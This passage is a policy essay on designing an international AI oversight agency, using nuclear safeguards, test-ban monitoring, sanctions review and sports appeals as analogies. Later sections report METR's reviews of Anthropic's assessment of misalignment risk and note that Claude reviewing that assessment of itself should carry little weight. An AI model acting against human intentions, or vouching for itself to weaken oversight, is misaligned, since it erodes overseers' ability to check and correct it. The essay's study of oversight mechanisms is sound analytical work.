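Before states accept a catch-all clause, they will want to know who gets to use it. Two nuclear bodies in Vienna, the IAEA and the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, have used both fixed numbers and staff judgment for decades. Their history is a poor fit for the common assumption that judgment gives power to the staff, while fixed numbers keep it with the council because governments themselves agree on the numbers.

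### Why states hire experts and then worry about them

Political scientists often treat an international agency as an agent that works for several principals, its member states. The states hire it because its staff know things their own officials do not, and because governments are more likely to believe a neutral body than a rival. But knowledgeable, independent staff are hard to supervise. States therefore keep control of the budget, the choice of Director-General and the approval of important steps, although each of these controls takes away some of the speed or credibility they wanted from the agency.

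A precise rule is another way to control the staff, because it leaves them less to interpret. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and four colleagues treat precision and delegation as separate features of a treaty. They point out that the states bound by a vague treaty usually interpret it themselves, because few treaties give a court or agency the authority to do so. A standard such as "unacceptable risk" would therefore give the staff power only if the treaty also let them apply it. Otherwise each government would decide whether its own companies' models were acceptable.

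Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international officials also have authority that no state gave them. People defer to them as impartial experts, and officials use that deference to define the categories everyone else uses. For example, the UN refugee agency's view of who counts as a refugee affects how governments treat those people. Staff of an AI agency would have similar power if they decided what counts as a single training run, even if the treaty set numerical thresholds.

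### Who holds each point of judgment

The table applies the five points of judgment to each design. The last column assumes a treaty in which a number decides most cases and staff can correct it.

| Point of judgment | Automatic trigger | Staff judgment | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | States that negotiate the treaty | Staff | States choose the main measure and staff can add others |
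| Setting the threshold | States that negotiate the treaty | Staff, case by case | States that negotiate the treaty |
| Measuring | Companies report and staff check, sometimes after a tip from a government | Staff test models that companies supply, and may use governments' intelligence | Companies, staff and governments, as in the other designs |
| Applying the result | Nobody in clear cases, staff in unclear ones | Staff | Staff in exceptional cases, often subject to the council |
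| Revising the threshold | States, including any that can block a change | Staff, with each new finding | Staff propose a change or act first, and the council confirms or stops it |

An automatic trigger first gives power to the states that negotiate it, which may not be the states on the council ten years later. A country that joins late has to accept a threshold that others chose. Once the trigger is set, any state that can block a revision has power over it. Suppose every council member must agree to a change, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing. A council of two would pass the change 90% of the time, but a council of 15 would pass it only 46% of the time.

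Blocking a revision also changes how strict the rule is in practice. A compute threshold gets looser as algorithms improve, so a government that wants its developers left alone can refuse to lower it. A threshold based on a test score gets stricter, because more models pass the test each year, and the same government would have to persuade the others to raise it. The choice of measure therefore affects which governments benefit from a deadlock.

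### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Experts set the best-known number in nuclear safeguards. When states negotiated the IAEA's model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, they told inspectors to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but did not say how much that was. The secretariat and an expert advisory group supplied the figures later in the decade. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

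People use the 25 kg figure to convert a stockpile into a number of bombs. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the IAEA's last count, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). About 265 kg of that is uranium-235, and dividing by 25 kg gives 10.6, which fits IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

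The figure also helps set the inspectors' timetable. Under the Safeguards Criteria, which date from the late 1980s, inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it needs enrichment or time in a reactor. The required chance of detection is 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. But the loss of 8 kg has no automatic legal consequence. The staff investigate and report, and the Board decides what the loss means.

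The fixed criteria made inspections regular, and states had little reason to suspect favouritism because inspectors treated similar plants alike. Inspectors concentrated on countries with large civilian nuclear industries, whether or not anyone suspected them, because the criteria assumed that any state might be able to build a bomb. They also looked mostly at sites that governments had declared. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, blames this practice in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* for the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. Iraq gained more from the fixed procedure than the Board or the staff did, because it could choose what to declare.

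The 8 kg figure has not changed since the 1970s. In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a state could make a weapon with much less and that the IAEA should cut the figure to about 1 kg. A lower figure would require more inspections, and Hibbs (2014) points out in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that governments have been unwilling to pay even for the routine inspections that a growing nuclear industry needs. States that control the budget can keep an old figure in place without voting on it.

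### Russia's objection to tailored inspections

After the discovery in Iraq, the staff began to assess each country as a whole, an approach they called the State-level concept. A group of staff studies all the available information about one country and writes an inspection plan for that country, instead of applying the same criteria everywhere. If the staff are confident that the country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium, they can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. By 2014 they had such plans for 53 countries and wanted to extend the practice to the rest.

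No one seriously objected until 2012, when Russia attacked the plan at the Board's meetings. According to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012), the main complaints were that staff would weigh country-specific factors, which could make their conclusions subjective, that they would use intelligence from governments with interests of their own, and that they claimed they could set safeguards policy without the Board's approval. Rockwood was surprised by the challenge, because Russia had supported earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, did not have the kind of agreement that the dispute was mainly about. Under the plan, however, Russia would lose influence over findings about other countries.

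Some of the complaints had substance. According to Hibbs, senior staff who had previously worked in laboratories and agencies linked to the US government had done much to shape the new approach. Russia also complained of a double standard, because the IAEA had pursued Iran over undeclared work but made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea, which had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. But the Board made that decision after the staff had reported the experiments, so governments that vote can apply a double standard at least as easily as staff can.

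The staff receive about 700,000 accounting entries a year from states with the main kinds of agreement, but only a small number of intelligence tips from states about other countries. A tip can still matter more than thousands of entries if it leads inspectors to a hidden site, so a state with good satellites and spies has considerable influence over where inspectors look. The staff check these tips against other evidence and have found some not credible.

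Russia has had this kind of influence too. In the early 1990s it gave the IAEA information about South Africa's nuclear weapons work. In 2002 it gave the agency evidence supporting its doubts about American allegations that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had done so, and it was right, but the United States invaded anyway. Rival sources can correct each other's bias, and staff can resist even the country that pays the largest share of their budget, although in this case they could not make it accept their conclusion.

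When member states asked for an explanation, the Director General gave them an 11-page report, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), promising that conclusions would rest on the secretariat's own findings. This did not satisfy the critics. The staff then held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and produced a much longer document. In it, they promised to use only six factors, including a country's technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors, such as whether it issues them visas.

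The Board took note of both reports, which in IAEA usage neither approves nor rejects them. The staff went ahead and have since written plans for more than 100 countries. They won mainly because they already had the authority they needed, so their opponents would have needed a majority to stop them. In return, the staff had to turn much of their judgment into written procedure.

The new approach requires fewer inspections and directs more attention to secret activity, but the staff faced about two years of argument over it and lost some of their reputation for neutrality. They had moved towards it partly because their budget was static. States that want every country to get the same inspections have to pay for them. Otherwise, the staff must choose which countries to inspect less.

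### Staff report, the Board finds

The Board makes any finding of non-compliance, as the Iranian case illustrates. Since 2019 Iran had failed to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The staff concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places, and that the staff could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board relied on the Director General's conclusions but made the finding of non-compliance itself.

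The vote to find Iran in non-compliance was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution and that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it. The decision rested on Iran having hidden material and refusing to explain it, not on an 8 kg threshold. The particles weighed almost nothing, so a purely numerical trigger might never have applied.

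The process was slow. The Board had passed five resolutions since June 2020 urging Iran to cooperate before it made the finding, and it then postponed the report to the Security Council. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the report required a separate resolution. That resolution passed on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

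Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding, and the United States followed. Israel had prepared the attack long before, so the vote did not cause it, but Iranian officials still blamed Grossi. Leaving the finding to the Board had done little to protect the staff. Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged sites, and the IAEA could not say what had happened to the uranium. A Board resolution from June (IAEA 2026) notes that the staff could not draw their usual yearly conclusion about Iran for 2025.

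An AI agency with a compute threshold would have the same problem if a government closed a data centre to inspectors, because the inspectors would have no count to compare with the threshold. The treaty could treat a refusal as a violation, but someone would still have to decide whether the government had refused or had a good reason for the delay. Iran, for example, said that safe access to the bombed sites was physically impossible.

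Governments tend to favour whichever body suits them at the time. In 2012 Russia wanted the Board, not the staff, to decide the future of safeguards. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) opposed action by the Board, arguing that the Director General's report had not asked for any. In September 2026 it joined China and Iran in warning that the referral could politicise a technical matter. These positions are compatible if the Board sets general policy and leaves individual cases to experts, but each time Russia backed the option that would restrain the Western states.

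Russia and China can veto decisions in the Security Council but not on the IAEA Board, where most decisions need only a simple majority. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council responded with demands and then sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose it. Hibbs (2020) judged that relations between the United States and Russia would largely determine how far the IAEA could press Iran. The staff's evidence mattered for the finding, but the great powers still controlled the response.

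### Data without a verdict

Staff at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) have less to decide. They run a worldwide network of stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. The treaty text published by CTBTO entitles every member state to equal access to all the data, raw and processed, and the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgment about what an event was to the states. The staff can report when and where something shook the ground, and they screen out events that look natural, but they do not declare that a country has tested a bomb.

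The treaty also lets states choose their own criteria. A government can have the data centre apply that government's test for suspicious events and send it the results, a service the treaty booklet lists as national event screening (CTBTO, 2023). Two governments can therefore apply different thresholds to the same measurements.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, only a state can request an on-site inspection, using data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own intelligence or both. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve. If the council concludes that a state has abused its right to request inspections, the council can suspend that right. No state has been able to use these rules because the treaty is not in force. It has 187 signatories, according to CTBTO (2025), but several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, including the United States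 and China. The staff run the monitoring network provisionally.

When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, governments received the network's first data in little more than an hour, before the country announced the test. This was an easy case for a system that issues no verdicts, because North Korea admitted the test.

In August 1997, some American officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used records available to scientists in several countries to place the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site, and identified it as an earthquake. By November the CIA accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion. The shared data let other people check the accusation, which made it hard for a powerful state to maintain.

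The arrangement gives Russia or China little reason to accuse the staff of bias, because the staff make no accusations themselves. But it does less for countries that have no experts to interpret the data. They can ask the data centre for its techniques and technical help, but in a dispute many would probably follow an ally's interpretation. A staff verdict would give a small state something to rely on besides the word of the United States, Russia or China.

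### An agency dominated by the United States and China

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch had identified, and China about 15%. Most developers of leading models are also in these two countries. Under either design, the two countries would therefore start with most of the chips, models and specialists that an AI agency needs.

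The IAEA Board's vote on Iran in June 2025 suggests how much the makeup of the council would matter. China voted against the finding, so the Board would not have made it if the United States and China had been the only members and both had needed to agree. In the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, either government could likewise protect its friends as well as its own companies.

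An automatic trigger would avoid such votes in individual cases but leave both governments with power over the threshold. A strict compute limit would initially constrain the United States more, because it would have to leave more chips idle. But once the limit was in force, developers in both countries could do more under it each year, and both governments might be content to leave it unchanged. The other members would share the risk but could not lower the limit. In that case, a fixed limit would favour two powerful states over the other members, and staff with the right to propose or make changes might be the only check on them.

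Governments with good intelligence would keep their advantage even under a fixed limit, because inspectors need to know where to look for hidden chips. *Article X* in If Anyone Builds It, from the earlier version of MIRI's draft, calls states' own information gathering a key source for the agency. A majority of the council must approve each surprise inspection. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours and can have at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes that number. Both that state and the state requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors.

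The last rule might reassure a government that fears spies, but it also lets a government reject the inspectors most likely to find something. Iran did this to the IAEA in 2023, when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Under the draft, the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments had to object before an inspection was expected. The draft also protects whistleblowers, who could give the agency a source of information that neither government controls.

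Under staff judgment, the choice of personnel would matter more than intelligence. If the agency hires for experience, it is quite likely that half of its model testers would come from American companies and institutes. China could then repeat Russia's complaint about the former US laboratory staff, even if every finding was correct. Limiting the number of staff from each country would make the agency look fairer but might exclude some of the best testers. The test-ban treaty requires its Director-General to put competence first and then recruit as widely as possible, which still leaves the difficult choice to one person.

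That treaty also limits the Director-General to two four-year terms, so in a second term the Director-General no longer needs a powerful state's support for reappointment. Funding gives states more lasting influence. The United States has long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an AI agency that had to ask two governments for most of its computing power would depend on them even more than the IAEA depends on the United States.

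For compute, the agency could copy the test-ban organisation by having meters in monitored data centres send the same records to Washington, Beijing and its own staff. Each could then add up the operations for itself. Any dispute would be about the definition of a run or the reliability of a meter, and neither country would have to trust the other's specialists. Sharing records would work much less well for tests of dangerous capabilities. A seismic record is harmless to share, but a model's parameters are worth billions, and the full results of a hacking test might reveal flaws that someone could exploit. States could share only the scores, but then they would again have to rely on whoever ran the test.

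Countries other than these two could also gain power. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods, as Belfield notes, and some of its most important companies are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If the three governments acted together, they could demand a say in the council in return for enforcing limits on chip exports. China would almost certainly oppose a seat for Taiwan. The IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan even though it is not a member, so an AI agency could probably arrange inspections there too, but this would not give Taiwan a vote.

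States without chips, models or intelligence services would probably gain most from staff who can make and publish a finding without the council's permission. These states could not use the finding to restrict an American or Chinese model, but they could refuse to let their hospitals and power companies use the model, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could veto the finding. The United States or China could respond by shutting the staff out, as Iran did to the IAEA's inspectors, and an AI agency would have far less to threaten them with than the Security Council had against Iran in 2006.

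## Reasons, peer review and appeal as checks on staff findings

A government is less likely to shut out the agency's staff if its companies can challenge the staff's conclusions. The council could hear these challenges, but its members might vote for their allies. States could also replace the staff's judgment with a numerical trigger, but they would then lose most of the benefit of hiring experts. National legal systems control officials who use judgment by making them explain each decision, letting other specialists examine it, and giving someone the power to overturn it.

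### What a reasoned finding contains

Suppose the staff find that the invented hacking model, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, can mount serious cyberattacks. If they publish only that sentence, the company has nothing to answer. A reasoned finding would have at least four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The model can take over a well-defended company network without human help |
| Evidence | It took over the test network in 7 of 10 attempts |
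| Uncertainty | The long-run success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%, and nobody was defending the network during the test |
| Dissent | One of the five assessors thinks a live security team would have stopped every attack |

To contest the finding, the company can dispute what "well-defended" means, ask for the test logs, run a better test, or base its case on the dissent. Written criteria also make it harder for staff to treat companies from different countries differently, because anyone can compare the findings. If the staff reworded a criterion, as Anthropic did with its weapons threshold in May 2026, they would have to explain the change.

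Published findings would also become precedents, but staff can depart from a precedent, unlike a compute threshold, if they explain why the new case is different.

Officials can also decide first and think of reasons later, so reasons are worth little unless someone can check the evidence. In 2001, for example, the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. This froze his assets around the world, and nobody told him what the evidence was. The EU's highest court annulled the European measures against him in 2008, largely for that reason. The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It found that most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but that the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

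### What can stay secret

An AI agency would have to keep some evidence out of its public findings, such as working attack code, steps towards a biological weapon, test questions it wants to reuse, companies' training methods and the names of informants. It could write a full version for reviewers and judges, a second for the developer that protects informants, and a third for the public. In the public version, the agency should at least state what it left out and whether the conclusion depends on it.

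METR already publishes statements of this kind. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore judge most of the argument for themselves.

In November, outsiders could not tell whether other experts would have read METR's evidence differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could describe some of what was missing, and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but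 would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also left different impressions. The public one described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes the private one as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a figure in the private version. Nothing in the public sentence was clearly false, but it would have left a reader more confident than the company was that the speed-up was below 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

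Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators such as METR, where Cotra works, are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can also see which of them are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, especially for an agency that wants to slow a race. Publishing the technical file a year later might help, because many of the training methods in it would be out of date by then, and outsiders could still find out whether the agency's experts had judged well.

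### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against human intentions) in high-stakes settings as low. It had rated the same risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

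The company and its reviewers therefore agreed on the rating but not on the reasons, and how long the rating will hold depends on the reasons. If good training makes a model safe, a more capable successor with the same training may be safe too. If the model is safe only because it lacks the ability to do much damage, the finding could be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives. METR's explanation would therefore give an agency a reason to test the next model early, which the "low" rating alone would not.

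Withheld material also affected this argument. The examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring were not public, so METR could tell readers that they were unfavourable, but readers could not check how unfavourable they were.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted their text or vetoed publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. In May, METR (2026) had also publicly disagreed with the company, finding that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published that review together with an updated one that accounted for planned changes to the report. Readers could compare the two reviews, and the company had to improve its argument.

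Under newer terms, six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But the November assessment shows that a right to publish conclusions is much less useful if the company can still remove the evidence.

Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A treaty could fix this by giving an outside panel its own right to the full file. The panel would examine the finding after the staff had made it, unlike WHO's Emergency Committee, which advises beforehand. The panel would publish its votes and any dissent, and the staff would have to answer each objection in writing. The review should also be automatic, because people who can request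 one may not. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust electing most of Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### What a review of the climate panel changed

Reviewers can also examine an expert body's procedures rather than a particular finding. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, contained a false claim about how soon the Himalayan glaciers could disappear, as PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) recounts. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

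The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) came out on 30 August, about four months after work began, under a $950,000 contract. The economist Harold Shapiro led a committee of twelve members from several countries and disciplines. The committee met three times, held public sessions and sent its draft to twelve other experts.

The InterAcademy Council's committee examined how the IPCC's own peer review had let the mistaken glacier claim through, but did not reassess the science. It found that the authors had not properly considered some reviewers' comments on the claim, and that authors elsewhere had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. The Council recommended stronger checks on how authors respond to comments, a more consistent way of describing uncertainty, and an executive committee that could act between the IPCC's full meetings.

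The IPCC's leaders replied to the review within a month in *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010). By May 2011 member governments had set up an executive committee, a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. However, they did not follow the reviewers' recommendation to give independent outsiders seats on the committee. An AI agency could commission a similar review every few years to find weaknesses that no single case would reveal. But a four-month review is too slow for a dispute about one model, and the agency's members could ignore any recommendations they disliked.

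### Who may appeal

An appeal tribunal can overrule the staff, while peer reviewers can only embarrass them. The developer of a restricted model would want a right to appeal. If nobody else had that right, the tribunal could correct false alarms but not cases where the staff failed to identify a dangerous model.

In the earlier invented example, a skilled panel restricted 9 of 10 dangerous models and 9 of 90 harmless ones. Suppose that all 18 developers appeal, and the tribunal frees 6 of the harmless models and 1 of the dangerous ones. Although 6 of its 7 reversals are correct, total harm rises from 19 to 23 if a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, and from 59 to 103 if it does 50 times as much. Suppose other states can also appeal when the staff decline to restrict a model, and the tribunal catches the dangerous model that the panel missed. Total harm then falls to 13 in the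 first case and 53 in the second. States that want appeals to make the system safer should therefore allow them against decisions not to restrict a model as well as decisions to restrict one.

The appellant could argue that the staff got the facts wrong, misread the criterion, broke their own procedure, or imposed a harsher restriction than the danger required. An appeal should not succeed just because the model is popular or was expensive to train.

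### How closely the tribunal looks

A standard of review sets how much the tribunal defers to the staff. The table applies three common standards to the model that succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts.

| Standard | What the tribunal asks | In the hacking case |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh assessment | Is the model dangerous? | It hears experts, may order another test, and reaches its own conclusion |
| Reasonableness | Could competent specialists have reached this conclusion? | It upholds the finding if serious experts consider the test realistic, even if the judges have doubts |
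| Manifest error | Did the staff make an obvious mistake? | It overturns the finding if someone left a password on the test network and the staff ignored this |

These standards are closer in practice than they look. EU courts check regulators' complex economic and technical assessments for manifest error. But in a 2005 merger case, the EU's highest court held that judges must also ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. In a dispute about hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges asked whether a country's risk assessment had coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence behind it, not whether it was correct.

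A fresh assessment protects the company best, but it moves the decision from specialists to judges who probably know less about AI. A check for manifest error would barely constrain lenient or biased staff. The middle standard seems best for judgments about capability. The tribunal could decide afresh those questions on which the staff have no special expertise, such as whether two training runs legally count as one, or whether a delay would have been enough instead of a ban.

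### Whether the restriction holds meanwhile

The tribunal also has to decide what happens to the model before it rules. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *D* the cost of delaying it if it is not. Keeping the restriction does less expected harm if:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If releasing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the restriction should hold even if the model has only a 2% chance of being dangerous. That ratio might suit an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so the ratio might be just 5, and the restriction should hold only if the chance of danger is above 17%. Both ratios are invented to illustrate a real difference between the two kinds of release. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, the tribunal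 could also allow a limited release to vetted customers.

### The sanctions Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson in 2009, after Kadi's first victory, for people on what is now its ISIL and al-Qaeda sanctions list. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson, who spends about four months collecting information from governments and another two discussing the case with the petitioner. The Ombudsperson then decides whether there is currently "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. The Ombudsperson examines the evidence afresh, but the governments have to meet only a low standard. The petitioner's assets stay frozen throughout the process.

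A recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to reject it or one of them sends the case to the Security Council. Governments keep the final say, but a government that wants to keep a name on the list has to act visibly. In the first decade of the Ombudsperson's office, the committee never overruled a recommendation. Kadi came off the list in 2012. The office had accepted 111 petitions by September 2024 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). In June 2025, the committee removed another entry after a report by the Ombudsperson (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

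An AI agency could use the same voting rule for appeals, so that neither the United States nor China could block a ruling alone. But it would have to avoid the weaknesses of the Ombudsperson's office. Intelligence services may refuse to show their evidence even to the Ombudsperson, and the petitioner does not see the full report. The post was also vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, and an AI company whose model was off the market could hardly wait that long for the agency to appoint a judge.

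### Laboratory limits and the sports tribunal

Anti-doping bodies combine fixed thresholds with appeals. For some substances, laboratories report a violation only above a set concentration, and an athlete can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which can review the facts and the law afresh. The rules presume that the laboratory did its work properly, so the athlete has to show an error that could have caused the result. A company that wants its model out of the EU's systemic-risk class has a similar burden.

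Chris Froome, a British cyclist, rebutted such a presumption without going to CAS. In September 2017 his urine contained 2,000 nanograms per millilitre of the asthma drug salbutamol, twice the limit. Cycling's governing body dropped the case in July 2018, after anti-doping officials accepted that a permitted dose could have produced the reading. Froome kept racing while the case was open and won the Tour of Italy.

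The Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu challenged the limit above which a test counts as positive. He had tested positive for growth hormone in 2011 and received a three-year ban. In 2013 CAS accepted that the test was sound and saw signs that he had taken the hormone, but cleared him because skiing's federation had not proved that the limits were statistically reliable. Since 2015 the World Anti-Doping Code has presumed that approved limits are scientifically valid, so an athlete now has to disprove them. A fixed trigger can therefore also be challenged before judges, who may have to consider how experts chose it.

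Anti-doping rules also allow appeals against lenient decisions. A Russian tribunal decided that the figure skater Kamila Valieva was not at fault for a positive test in December 2021, but the World Anti-Doping Agency appealed, and CAS banned her for four years. A special panel had taken only days to decide that she could skate at the Beijing Olympics in February 2022, but the final ruling did not come until January 2024.

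Doping disputes are easier to settle than AI disputes because each sample reaches the laboratory in two bottles, sealed in front of the athlete at collection. If the athlete disputes the result from the first bottle, the laboratory opens and tests the second. An AI agency could copy this by sealing the exact version of the model it tested, along with the tools, settings and logs, so that a tribunal could order the same test again. The sealed copy would attract thieves, so it should probably stay in the developer's data centre under the agency's lock.

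### A timeline for one contested finding

Suppose the Director-General orders the company to delay the release of its hacking model. A fast but fairly realistic procedure might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General issues an urgent order, and staff seal a copy of the model |
| 3 | The staff give the company brief reasons and the test logs |
| 7 | A duty judge decides whether the order holds during the review |
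| 14 | The staff publish full reasons, with redactions |
| 42 | An outside panel reports, with any dissent |
| 49 | The Director-General confirms, narrows or withdraws the order |
| 60 | The deadline for an appeal passes |
| 90 | The tribunal rules |

Under the 30-day limit in MIRI's draft, the order would lapse 12 days before the panel reported, unless the council approved it on the staff's reasons alone. The order would have to last 90 days to protect the public while the company completed a full appeal.

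Even 90 days is long compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic published four system cards between April and the beginning of September 2026, or about one every 38 days. At that rate, a company would have two newer models ready before the tribunal ruled on the first. METR's October review came 67 days after Anthropic published its risk report and 97 days after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. Anthropic had released a newer model by the time the review came out. The panel in this timeline would have only 28 days, but it would have a narrower question to answer and could start with the staff's complete file.

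The agency can make the delay less damaging by tying its finding to the capability instead of the model's name. The restriction would then also apply to any successor that does at least as well on the same tests, unless the developer showed a relevant difference, and the tribunal's ruling would still matter on day 90. If the company won, however, it could not recover the three months, and a rival might have taken its customers. The agency could reduce this harm by settling the easiest cases at day 7, when a faulty test may already be obvious.

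### Money and a small circle of experts

Rich developers would make better use of these rights. They could hire lawyers, repeat the staff's tests with more computing power and appeal every finding, while a small company might give up after the first letter. Sport has had this problem. The Italian cyclist Diego Ulissi received a nine-month ban after a salbutamol reading of 1,900 in 2014, slightly below Froome's. The evidence in the two cases differed, so money may not explain the outcomes, but Froome could afford more scientific help than most riders. An AI agency could pay for one independent retest in every case, limit the length of submissions, charge no fees and give small developers a technical adviser. These measures would reduce the advantage of rich developers but not remove it, and a large company might still use appeals to exhaust a small staff. The tribunal could discourage that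 by rejecting weak appeals quickly and making the loser pay.

Independent experts may be harder to find than money. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. If the agency's staff, the outside panel and the tribunal's advisers all come from the same social circle, all three reviews may make the same mistake.

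Not all reviewers need to be specialists in frontier models. A statistician can judge whether ten attempts support a conclusion, a network engineer can judge whether the test network was realistic, and a judge can check whether the staff answered the dissent. The InterAcademy Council's committee included people from many fields when it examined how an error about glaciers had survived review by climate scientists. The agency could reserve some panel seats for such outsiders and bar anyone who had recently worked for the developer or one of its rivals.

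Companies may also offer AI reviewers, which are fast and plentiful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. An AI system could usefully check calculations or search thousands of pages of logs for things the staff missed. But Claude's favourable opinion should count for very little when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.
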